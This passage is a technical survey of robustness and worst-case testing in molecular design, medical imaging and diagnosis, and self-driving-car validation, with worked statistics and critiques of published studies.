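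Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, showed how easily a program can exploit a docking score. Their program, Saturn, generates molecules and learns from their scores. They set it to optimise only the docking score for the protein ClpP. Within 10,000 evaluations it matched the best scores of other programs, most of which had used 400,000. However, the top-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, and they did poorly on a standard measure of drug-likeness. Such molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve badly, but they still get good docking scores. Guo and Schwaller concluded that they were "not meaningful molecules".

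They then added the missing requirements to the objective. One version of Saturn also had to produce molecules for which another program could find a synthesis route. In a second version, the molecules also had to be drug-like and do well on a measure of structural simplicity. The table compares both versions with RGFN, an earlier program that assembles molecules from known reactions and optimises only the docking score. A hit is a molecule with a docking score below −10 that differs clearly from the other hits.

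| Objective | Evaluations | Hits | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness (0 to 1) | Synthesis route found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking only (RGFN) | 400,000 | not reported | 526 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Docking and synthesis route (Saturn) | 1,000 | 49 | 442 | 0.36 | 84% |
| All four requirements (Saturn) | 1,000 | 4 | 368 | 0.70 | 91% |

Drug-likeness stayed low until it became part of the objective. The extra requirements also reduced the number of hits from 49 to 4, perhaps because many of the 49 scored well only by being large and greasy. Each new requirement is also another formula that a search can exploit. Guo and Schwaller stress that a computed route doesn't guarantee that a chemist can make the molecule. They mention an earlier project that ordered 70 molecules designed from known reactions and received 58. Nobody made or tested the Saturn molecules, so it is unknown whether any of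 them binds.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to lower the surrogate's predictions for unfamiliar designs. In the *conservative objective models* of Trabucco and colleagues, training repeatedly runs the design search against the current surrogate and lowers the predictions for the designs the search finds. This closely resembles adversarial training, with the design search as the attack. A simpler option is to estimate each prediction's uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the prediction. In the example with 100 badly misjudged molecules, subtracting two standard deviations from each score would reduce the expected number that outscore the best ordinary candidate from 14 to about 0.2.

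That calculation works only if the surrogate is uncertain about the molecules it predicts wrongly, but neural networks' uncertainty estimates are often unreliable, as Kim and colleagues note in their review of offline optimisation. Pessimism also rejects excellent designs whenever they are unusual.

Researchers can also restrict the search to designs close to the training data. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) derived a bound on how often a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. The bound grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the training data. In an experiment with a simple mathematical function, they used three methods to train surrogates on the worst 60% of the points. For all three methods, ranking errors became more frequent farther from the data.

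Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimism when the best designs are too far from the data. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it only gives an upper limit on the error, which could be much lower. A simpler argument supports a version of the claim. Two potency functions can agree on every tested molecule and disagree everywhere else. A method that uses only data from the tested molecules will select the same designs in both cases, and those designs may be bad in one of them.

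Staying close to the data also requires a distance measure that tracks the model's error, and the usual measures may not. The Mac1 study and Zhang and colleagues both found that similarity to the training data hardly predicted whether a co-folding model would get a pose right. Activity cliffs are even harder, because the error can be large for a molecule that differs from a tested one by a single atom.

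A third approach changes what the surrogate learns. A surrogate whose predictions are all two log units too high has a large squared error but still picks the best molecule. Some researchers therefore train it to put pairs of designs in the right order. If $x_1$ is better than $x_2$, the loss in the method of Lyu and colleagues is

$$\max\big(0,\ \beta-(h(x_1)-h(x_2))\big),$$

which is zero once the better design leads by a margin $\beta$. Most of their training pairs combine a design from the top 20% of the data with one from the rest, so the surrogate concentrates on the distinction that matters for the search.

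They tested the method on five design tasks: two simulated robots, a superconductor and two DNA sequences. A score of 1 equals the best design in the full dataset, most of which the methods never see. On the shorter DNA task, the best design in the training data scored 0.439. The best surrogate method since 2024 without a ranking loss scored 0.889, an earlier ranking method 0.982, and the new one 0.988. On the other four tasks, the ranking methods led the best other surrogate by less than the variation between runs. The two ranking methods also differed from each other by less than that variation on all five tasks. Ranking losses therefore clearly helped on only one of the five. They also don't remove the rare, very large errors, because a badly overrated molecule still ranks first.

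Checking predictions against a second model can remove some of those errors if the two models fail in different ways. In the Mac1 study, AlphaFold3's pose errors had a correlation of 0.72 with Chai-1's and 0.45 with docking's. Docking is therefore a better check on AlphaFold3 than another co-folding model, even though docking is less accurate.

The most dependable check is to make and test the molecules, then retrain the surrogate on the results, including the failures. A project that can test more candidates can accept more overoptimism. In the design benchmark, each method can propose 128 designs and only the best counts, so a method with 127 failures and one success gets a high score. That standard is fair for a laboratory that can test 128 molecules in a week, but not for a company that has to choose one for a clinical trial.

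## Medical diagnosis: scanners, images and patients' words

A patient usually gets one scan and one diagnosis, whereas a laboratory can make 128 molecules and keep the one that works. Other patients' correct diagnoses don't make up for a wrong one. Medical researchers still disagree about whether hospitals need to worry about errors that only a worst-case search would find.

### The dispute over protected hospitals

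Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, surveyed the technical and legal demands on medical models. They treat adversarial examples as a security problem, and their argument is short:

1. An adversarial example is an input that a malicious person has crafted.
2. Inside a hospital, only authorised staff can give inputs to the model.
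3. So crafted inputs "are not a concern" there.

They make an exception for systems that patients use at home or that outsiders can reach over a network. They also warn that making a model robust to crafted inputs doesn't necessarily help it handle natural distribution shift, which they regard as a severe problem in medicine. They recommend testing for that problem with data from other hospitals, equipment and groups of patients.

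Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, recommend worst-case searches even though a hospital may have no attackers, because the searches show how a model behaves under extreme conditions. As an illustration, they trained a network to outline the liver in CT images, using a dataset of 131 patients with liver tumours. On the test images, its outlines had an overlap score of 0.857 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They then changed each pixel of an image slightly in whichever direction raised the loss. The image looked almost the same, but the network's outline was clearly worse.

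Mercolli and colleagues propose to manage such failures the way radiotherapy departments manage particle accelerators, which have many parts that can break. Staff map the whole clinical process and list how each step could fail. They estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be, then focus their checks on the largest risks. A worst-case search can add failures that nobody had thought of to this list, but it can't estimate how likely they are. The search in the paper's example also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which vendors rarely disclose. Mercolli and colleagues therefore ask vendors to document which changes they tested and how the model performed.

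The two positions are compatible because Petersen and colleagues discuss who makes the change, while Mercolli and colleagues discuss how to score it. The survey also contains two good reasons for worst-case tests in hospitals. Medical developers can't release a poor prototype and learn from its mistakes. And people who supervise an automated system that is nearly always right soon trust it too much, especially under time pressure, so staff are likely to miss the rare failures. But the liver example doesn't show that such a failure will occur in a hospital, because the noise was tuned pixel by pixel to one network and no scanner produces noise that way.

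### What went wrong in clinics

In a well-known failure that Beede and colleagues described in 2020, a system that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the back of the eye (fundus images) rejected images in Thai clinics because of poor lighting. Petersen and colleagues recommend rejecting doubtful inputs as a safeguard. A rejection is better than a wrong diagnosis, but it leaves the patient without a result, and accuracy on the accepted images doesn't count these patients. If a system rejects 20% of images and is right about 95% of the rest, only 76% of patients get a correct answer. Anyone who designs a worst-case test for such a system has to decide whether a rejection counts as a failure.

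Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that X-ray models for pneumonia relied on marks specific to each hospital. These marks help predict pneumonia because its rate differs between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals send equally many X-rays to a test set, and 30% of patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A model that only recognises the hospital would put 94% of the sick patients and 42% of the healthy ones in the high-risk group. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, would be 0.76 overall but 0.5 within either hospital, the same as guessing.

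Scoring this model by its worst hospital shows at once that it fails, while the pooled score makes it look mediocre but useful. A search over tiny pixel changes might also make the model fail, but it wouldn't show the developer why. Petersen and colleagues list similar cases. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin influenced a melanoma detector, and a hip fracture system relied mainly on patient traits and hospital routines, almost regardless of the X-ray.

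### Recent tests on medical images

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured how often two standard networks classify images correctly after random damage. They used the part of the MedMNIST v2 collection that contains 107,180 small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of unaltered test images correctly. It was right 77% of the time under random changes in colour saturation, 66% when the image was out of focus, and 40% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 did better on out-of-focus images, at 72%, but about the same under motion blur, at 41%.

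Zhang and colleagues argue that this probabilistic score is more practical for medicine than a worst-case score. Their experiment can't show whether that is true, because they ran no worst-case search. When averaged over images, their score is the average-case accuracy under one kind of damage. The score varies enough between kinds of damage to matter in practice. For example, a laboratory whose slide scanner vibrates needs the 40% figure, which an average over all six kinds would hide.

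Tests that use general image damage also miss faults specific to medical equipment. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 kinds of change, 28 of them specific to medical imaging. These include streaks around metal implants in CT, ghost images in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and uneven stains on tissue samples. Each kind had up to five levels of severity, which a program set by adjusting the strength of the change until the altered image reached a chosen similarity to the original. Of the 15 kinds most damaging to models that outline organs and lesions, nine were specific to medical imaging.

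The benchmark's main score is the mean drop over all kinds of change, so it measures average effects. It gives metal streaks the same weight as slight blur, but changes matched for similarity can differ in frequency. A hospital may see metal streaks weekly and slight blur every hour, so it would have to reweight the results by its own fault records.

Even so, mean accuracy can change which model to choose. On questions about medical images, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell 36 percentage points, from 67% on clean images to 31% on altered ones. GPT-4o-mini's fell about 6 points from 50%. Both models are now old. By the break-even formula, Gemini is the better choice unless more than about 56% of images are damaged. That threshold may be even less relevant to ordinary faults, because the 36-point drop probably describes severe damage. The most harmful kinds of change in this task lowered accuracy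 by only about 8 points on average.

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, searched for damaging changes to chest X-rays. They trained a DenseNet121 network on 600 X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, and tested it on 150 more. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2.1% of the brightness range, the smallest limit they tried. For healthy patients, it fell from 78% to 42%.

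The true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than 62.0%, because the search took only one step in the direction that raised the loss. At about twice the limit, measured accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.0%. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the limit, since every change that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one, so the search must have missed some damaging changes. With 150 images, chance also makes the 62.0% uncertain by about eight points either way.

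Gabriel and Yusuf didn't test random changes, which usually do far less damage than noise found by searching for the most harmful changes. Their results therefore don't support their argument that models in clinics may already be failing because scanner calibration and image compression change pixels by similar amounts. Their attempted defence may be more relevant to clinics. They slightly blurred the altered images, hoping to remove the harmful noise, and accuracy dropped to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three classes. They didn't report how blur affects unaltered X-rays, but if blur alone does this much damage, a slightly out-of-focus scanner is a greater danger to this network than the noise they searched for.

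### Whether the scores rank models alike

Mansur and colleagues tested four chest X-ray models against changes found by search and against unintended changes. One of their searches starts with a large random change that flips the prediction, then shrinks that change step by step while keeping the prediction flipped. The table shows the AUROC at the strongest setting of each test. The last two rows summarise the three unintended changes.

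| Change | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Searched | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brightness raised | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Contrast raised | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Average of the three | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lowest of the three | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

I-JEPA ranks last under the search but first when the image is too bright or has too much contrast, so a hospital that used the search to predict which model performs best with a badly set scanner would choose wrongly. The search was also weak, with only 80 queries per image, so the unchanged scores of X-WIN and RadJEPA are poor evidence that no damaging change exists.

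This reversal comes mostly from comparing two different perturbation sets. When the average and the worst case are both taken over the three unintended changes, the rankings differ much less. CheXWorld is last on both. The other three models are practically tied on average, between 0.587 and 0.597, while X-WIN leads by 0.03 in the worst setting, which may be chance. For these models, the choice of changes to test affects the ranking more than the choice between averaging over them and taking the worst.

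### False detail in reconstructed scans

Scanners can also mislead doctors before anyone tries to classify an image. An MRI scanner doesn't record a picture directly. It records measurements

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where $x$ is the true image, $A$ describes how the scanner measures it, and $e$ is noise. To keep the scan short, the scanner usually takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many different images fit the same data. A classical program picks among them with a fixed mathematical rule. *Total-variation minimisation*, for example, prefers images with large smooth areas and few edges. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what such images tend to look like. Its pictures are often sharper, but it may add detail that isn't in the patient or remove detail that is.

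Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) started a long dispute with *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which tested six networks for MRI and CT. They searched for tiny changes to the image or the measurements that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. For several networks, nearly invisible changes produced severe distortions, some of which a doctor could mistake for anatomy. The same changes did not affect classical methods.

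They also added small details that were clearly visible in the original, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether the networks' images still showed them. One network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased them all. The network Deep MRI kept them perfectly, although it was among the least stable under tiny changes. Three of the networks produced worse images when the scanner took more measurements than it had for their training data.

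Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, objected that this comparison was unfair. Antun and colleagues had searched for the changes that hurt the networks, but not for those that would hurt the classical methods most. Genzel and colleagues searched against both, solving

$$\max_{e}\ \|\text{Rec}(Ax+e)-x\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|e\|_2\le\eta,$$

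where $\text{Rec}$ is the reconstruction method and $\eta$ limits the total size of the noise. They trained more than 25 networks, which took over two years of computing time on graphics processors. In every setting, including real knee scans, at least one network withstood the search as well as total-variation minimisation did. The worst noise did much more damage than random noise of the same size to the classical method too. They also identified a likely cause of the earlier failures. Networks trained on measurements without noise can become unstable, and adding random noise during training largely cures this.

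Genzel and colleagues don't claim that all networks are stable, and there is a mathematical reason why some accurate ones can't be. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), which Antun co-wrote, sets it out. Let $x$ be an image with a small tumour and $x'$ the same image without it, and suppose the scanner can barely tell them apart, so that $\|Ax-Ax'\|\le\eta$. If a method reconstructs both images to within $\eta$, then by the triangle inequality

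$$\|\text{Rec}(Ax)-\text{Rec}(Ax')\|\ \ge\ \|x-x'\|-2\eta.$$

A change of size $\eta$ in the measurements is therefore enough to make the tumour appear or vanish with any method, classical or learned, that gets both images right. A stable method must get at least one of them wrong, for instance by never showing the tumour, which is no better for the patient. The paper shows that under certain conditions the instability affects a whole region of possible measurements, so random noise has some chance of triggering it. That chance could be high enough for it to happen every week, or so low that it never happens in practice.

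*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) is consistent with both sides' results. It notes strong evidence that networks can't be both very accurate and stable when noise is tiny, and shows that they can be very robust, relative to the noise, when noise is high.

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for tiny changes to raw knee and brain data that would add a short white line to the reconstructed image without altering the rest. They managed to add the line with two widely used reconstruction networks, but the distortion often spread well beyond it, creating false folds in brains and changing the shape of knee joints. They then tried to detect the false images by comparing each one with a classical reconstruction of the same data, but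 standard measures of image quality gave almost the same range of values for altered and unaltered scans.

These findings seem to contradict those of Genzel and colleagues, but the two groups tested different networks and measured damage differently. Genzel and colleagues trained their own networks with added noise, whereas Buğday and colleagues used networks that others had already trained. Genzel and colleagues also measured the error over the whole image. A false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 0.1% of a 320 by 320 image, so a network can have a low total error and still add a false detail that determines the diagnosis.

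Buğday and colleagues also conclude that ordinary noise can easily produce false detail, but they didn't run their networks on random noise of the same size. Antun and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that large statistical tests might show such artefacts to be infrequent. Hospitals most need to know how often they occur in real scans, but none of the experiments described here has measured this. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) continues the theoretical work and examines the limits of reconstruction and provable ways to assess it.

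### How patients describe their symptoms

Patients make unintended changes whenever they describe the same illness in different words. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 clinical texts, based on 200 cases, for testing how such changes affect advice. For half of the cases, a language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hesitant phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe", or added exclamations and words like "really". The other half became conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, which were then summarized.

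Four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The students, whom the study calls clinicians, recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models did. Changes of format affected the students' advice most. When they read summaries, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests about 20% less often, while the models' average advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out something important, in which case the students were right to change their advice.

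The study also reports that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. It bases this on *mutual information*, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. This is a poor measure of stability for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never recommended home care. If a model recommends it in 2% of cases and never changes its answer, its mutual information is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms). Students who recommend it in 40% of cases and change 20% of their answers, equally in both directions, score 0.18, so they look more stable than the model even though its answers never change.

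*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) gives better evidence from a larger benchmark, with 6,232 texts and over 226,000 answers from five models. It uses similar changes of gender and tone and asks the same three questions. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience took part, and the correct answer for each case was the majority vote of three physicians who read the original text.

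On original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. When patients used more colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model with the lowest accuracy on original texts, never lost more than 4. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. (All five models are well behind the current ones.)

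A rewording might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the selection kept only cases where at least two of the three physicians who read each altered text gave the correct answer. The models' losses are still evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the selection did not make the models more likely to fail.

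Averaging across questions can hide as much variation as averaging across wordings. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost less than one point when judging whether patients could manage at home, but 19.5 points when judging whether they needed a test or referral.

### Scoring every wording

These headline results average over cases, so they don't show how many patients would get correct advice however they described their symptoms. Suppose there are $n$ versions of each case, and a model's accuracy on version $i$ is $a_i$. The share of cases it gets right in every version lies somewhere in the range

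$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)\Big)\ \le\ \text{share}\ \le\ \min_i a_i .$$

A model with 90% accuracy on each of five versions could have a strict score anywhere from 50% to 90%. The score is 90% if the model fails on the same cases in every version, which means that it lacks medical knowledge and wording makes no difference. The score is 50% if it fails on different cases in each version, and half the patients could then get wrong advice because of how they speak. MedPerturb includes every model's answer to every version, so anyone can calculate how often the advice stays the same without having to rerun the models.

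The second half of Gabriel and Yusuf's audit shows that a strict score can change which model ranks higher. They wrote 20 cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and English with Yoruba influences, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B and N-ATLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Yoruba-influenced | Average | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% | 60% | 68% | 55–60% |
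| N-ATLAS | 85% | 55% | 75% | 72% | at most 55% |

The last column follows from the published counts. Llama was right on 16 cases in English, and its diagnosis varied between versions in five cases, so it was right in all three versions on at least 11 cases. It was right in all three on at most 12, its total for the Yoruba-influenced version. N-ATLAS has the better average, but its strict score is at best equal to Llama's. With 20 cases, each case is worth five percentage points, so the results illustrate the method but don't establish which model is better.

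For a clinic in Nigeria, the Pidgin column may be more useful than either summary. Someone who speaks Pidgin will face the 55% accuracy at every visit, because people don't choose a language at random each time. This is a worst-group score, and the clinic can judge how much it matters from the languages its patients speak. The strict score suits differences that vary from day to day, such as tone. Developers can also use it to list the cases where advice depends on wording, which physicians can then review.

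A strict score depends heavily on which changes count. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about lung cancer. On questions that required a treatment decision, the model scored 0.62 with the original wording, 0.60 with irrelevant details added, and 0.33 with a false medical claim added. Patients do misremember what a doctor told them, so false claims are a realistic unintended change. But a good answer then has to correct the claim, which is a different task from giving the same advice when a question is reworded. A strict score that combined the two tasks would be hard to interpret.

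Language models can give different answers to the same text, so some failures would occur without any rewording. Asking the original question five times and counting how often all five answers are right would show how much of the strict score's drop is due to wording.

It would be harder to hold physicians to the same standard. In both benchmarks, different people answered the different versions of a case, because anyone who read a second version would recognise it. The medical students in MedPerturb agreed with one another only moderately. A strict score calculated from such answers would count ordinary disagreement between doctors as sensitivity to wording, and would make physicians look less consistent than they are.

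## Autonomous driving: searching for rare failures

Developers of self-driving cars have much more test data than hospitals do. Waymo reports on its safety page that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Those miles show that the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. But they don't show how often the cars will kill someone, and they gave no warning of the failures that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026.

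### What safe miles can prove

Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average. A driverless car with the same rate $r$ has a probability of

$$e^{-rm}$$

of driving $m$ miles without a fatal crash. For 271.3 million miles this is $e^{-2.713}$, or 6.6%. Even a perfect record over all of Waymo's miles would therefore fall just short of showing, at the usual 95% level, that its cars kill no more often than people do. By the $3/n$ rule that takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or almost 14 years for a hundred cars that drive day and night at 25 miles per hour. After a single fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. If the cars' true rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that they were better. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately,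 because it has too few miles for a significant result.

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 182, but would have had about 1,023 at the human rate of 3.77 per million miles. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would be less informative. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service, but a fault introduced last week will hardly show in the total. Problems in rare conditions are also hard to see. If one mile in 100,000 has some unusual road layout, the total includes only about 2,700 such miles. Even with no failures on any of them, a developer could claim only that the car fails on fewer than about one such mile in 900.

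### Three ways to use a simulator

A simulator lets developers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Let $x$ be the full list of random events in one simulated drive, such as sensor errors and a pedestrian's movements. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of $x$, and let $E$ be the set of lists that lead to a failure, usually a collision.

*Falsification* looks for any $x$ in $E$. The program usually measures how far the car was from failing, for example by its smallest distance from the pedestrian, and changes $x$ to reduce that margin until the car fails. One such case refutes the claim that the car never fails. Falsification doesn't use the probability $p$, so it is a worst-case search like those researchers run on images.

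*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_x\ p(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in E.$$

The program solves it by trial and error:

1. It resets the simulator to a starting scene.
2. It chooses a disturbance for the next fraction of a second, such as a sensor error and a change in the pedestrian's speed.
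3. The simulator moves the car and the pedestrian, then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the car has failed.
4. The program continues until the car fails or time runs out. It then adjusts its choices to find a more probable failure in later attempts.

*Importance sampling* estimates the total probability of failure, $P(E)$. Ordinary simulation draws $x$ from $p$ and counts failures, which takes a very long time if they are rare. Importance sampling draws from another distribution $q$ that makes failures common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

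$$\hat P(E)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_i\in E]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

A failure that is a thousand times more common under $q$ than under $p$ counts as a thousandth of a failure.

### A worked example at a crossing

A car approaches a crossing at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. It starts braking when its sensor reports a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, which leaves a margin of 4 metres. Two errors can use up this margin. The sensor can overstate the distance by $u$ metres, and the tracking software can react $w$ seconds later than usual, during which the car travels another $10w$ metres. The car hits the pedestrian if

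$$u+10w\ge 4.$$

Suppose the two errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for $u$ and 0.05 seconds for $w$. The tester allows distance errors of up to 5 metres and extra delays of up to 0.5 seconds.

| Disturbance | Distance error | Extra delay | Speed at impact | Density relative to the likeliest collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging | 5 m | 0.50 s | 7.7 m/s | $4\times10^{-25}$ |
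| Collision that falsification might find | 1 m | 0.40 s | 3.2 m/s | $5\times10^{-12}$ |
| Likeliest collision | 3.2 m | 0.08 s | barely touches | 1 |

The program finds the most likely collision by minimising $u^2+(w/0.05)^2$, the sum of the squared errors, each measured in standard deviations, over the combinations of errors that use up the whole margin. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by how plausible they are rather than by how much damage they do.

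The two rankings suggest different repairs. In the most damaging case, delay and distance error each account for 5 metres. In the most likely collision, distance error accounts for 3.2 of the 4 metres, so the developer should improve the distance sensor first. The total probability of a collision is $1.7\times10^{-4}$ per approach, or one in about 5,800 approaches. Halving the typical distance error reduces it to about 8 in a billion, while halving the variation in delay reduces it only to about 5 in 100,000.

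The most likely collision is the mildest, because more severe ones need larger errors. A tester who cares mainly about serious injuries therefore has to define $E$ to include only severe collisions. If only impacts above 4 m/s count, the probability falls to about 3 in 10 million, and the most likely collision involves an error of 4.5 metres and a delay of 0.11 seconds.

Ordinary simulation would need about 577,000 approaches to estimate the original probability with a standard error of 10%. Importance sampling can do it with about 400 if it centres its draws on the likeliest collision. Half of those draws end in a collision, and each collision gets a weight of

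$$e^{\,6.4-3.2(u+10w)},$$

which is 0.0017 for one that barely touches the pedestrian and less for all others.

Such savings depend on a correct $p$. Suppose that in one approach in 1,000 a software fault makes the car lose the pedestrian for half a second, and the probability model omits this fault. The car travels 5 metres during the delay, so most of these approaches end in a collision, and the true collision probability is about one in 1,000. Importance sampling would still return one in 5,800, and adaptive stress testing would still point to the distance sensor. Falsification could find the problem, because it doesn't use $p$ and the tester allowed half-second delays. Falsification is therefore worth running even when the developer expects only accidental faults, at least until somebody has measured how often large delays occur.

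### What the searches have found

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car driving towards a crossing at 25 miles per hour. A search program controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of position and speed. The program lost 10,000 points if the drive ended without a collision, plus 1,000 points for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. At each earlier step, it also lost $\log(1+M)$ points, where $M$ measures how far the disturbance was from its expected value, in standard deviations. The highest possible score was zero, for a collision that needed no disturbance.

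One scene came close to that, with a score of −1.7. The pedestrian kept walking and the car hit them, because its software ignored people until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues concluded that the car should look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenes, with best scores of −62 and −52, a pedestrian turned towards the car. The researchers blamed the pedestrian for these collisions, which gave the developer nothing to fix. They proposed counting only collisions that were the car's fault, which would require a formal definition of fault.

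Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, found collisions in all three scenes that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible events. According to the paper, it also needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but this holds for only two of the scenes. In the scene where the pedestrian kept walking, it needed 800,000 steps, about 43% of the 1.85 million that tree search needed.

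The step penalty also doesn't quite match the stated goal. For normally distributed disturbances, the logarithm of the density falls by $M^2/2$, whereas the penalty is $\log(1+M)$. Under the normal model, one jolt of ten standard deviations lowers the log density by 50, while ten consecutive disturbances of one standard deviation each lower it by 5 in total, so the small disturbances are far more probable. The penalty in the experiment is 2.4 for the jolt and 6.9 for the small disturbances, so the program scores the jolt higher. Its best collision may therefore not be the most probable one.

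Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found two further problems with the original method, which tends to find collisions that no car could avoid and to repeat the same kinds of collision. When they added knowledge about driving to the score, the search found a wider range of useful failures.

The method came from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. The paper also presents a version of the method that looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. A company that updates its software often could use this to search directly for failures in a new version that the old one avoided.

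Later work, *How Do We Fail?* (2022), added realistic sensor faults by searching for damaging patterns of false reflections from simulated bad weather. In one scene, false reflections made a neighbouring vehicle appear to turn right when it was accelerating straight ahead. The software therefore predicted that the vehicle would cut in front of the test car, an error that could cause needless braking in traffic. The disturbances were fairly small, and a comparison method found no failure in that scene.

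### From the simulator to the road

Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian, on average, keeps walking straight at a constant speed. Real pedestrians look at the car, hesitate or run, and the researchers left a better model to future work. The assumption matters more for adaptive stress testing than for falsification, because a poor model of behaviour can cause the wrong failure to be ranked as the most likely.

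A developer can check a simulated failure by repeating the scene on a test track. A simulation that finds no failures is much harder to check, because the simulator includes only what its builders thought of. Waymo reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The sample consists of crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include crashes that only a machine would cause.

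### The operating domain

Developers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which the system should work, such as road types, weather and speeds. These conditions are the car's *operating domain*, usually called an "operational design domain" in the industry. The domain limits what a vehicle must handle, much as a perturbation set limits the changes to an input that a model must handle. Waymo's cars can drive without supervision only inside their domain. Waymo's published figures don't cover snow, for example, because its main cities get hardly any.

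Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that when a model fails on slightly altered or abnormal inputs, the underlying fault is usually in the requirements, which describe the operating domain badly or misstate how often each kind of input occurs in it. When conventional software crashes on an odd input, aviation engineers already conclude that the requirements should have specified how to handle it. Pai proposes giving a model a single allowance for errors, divided between failures on abnormal inputs and ordinary mistakes. The allowance would weight abnormal inputs by how often they occur, which makes this an average-case standard over a carefully described domain.

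Pai's own example shows what that standard can hide. A system warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. It takes 12 pictures of the sign, and a neural network has to recognise the sign in at least 6 of them. The network may miss it in at most 10% of pictures. If misses are independent, the chance of seven or more is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,12-i}\approx 5\times10^{-5},$$

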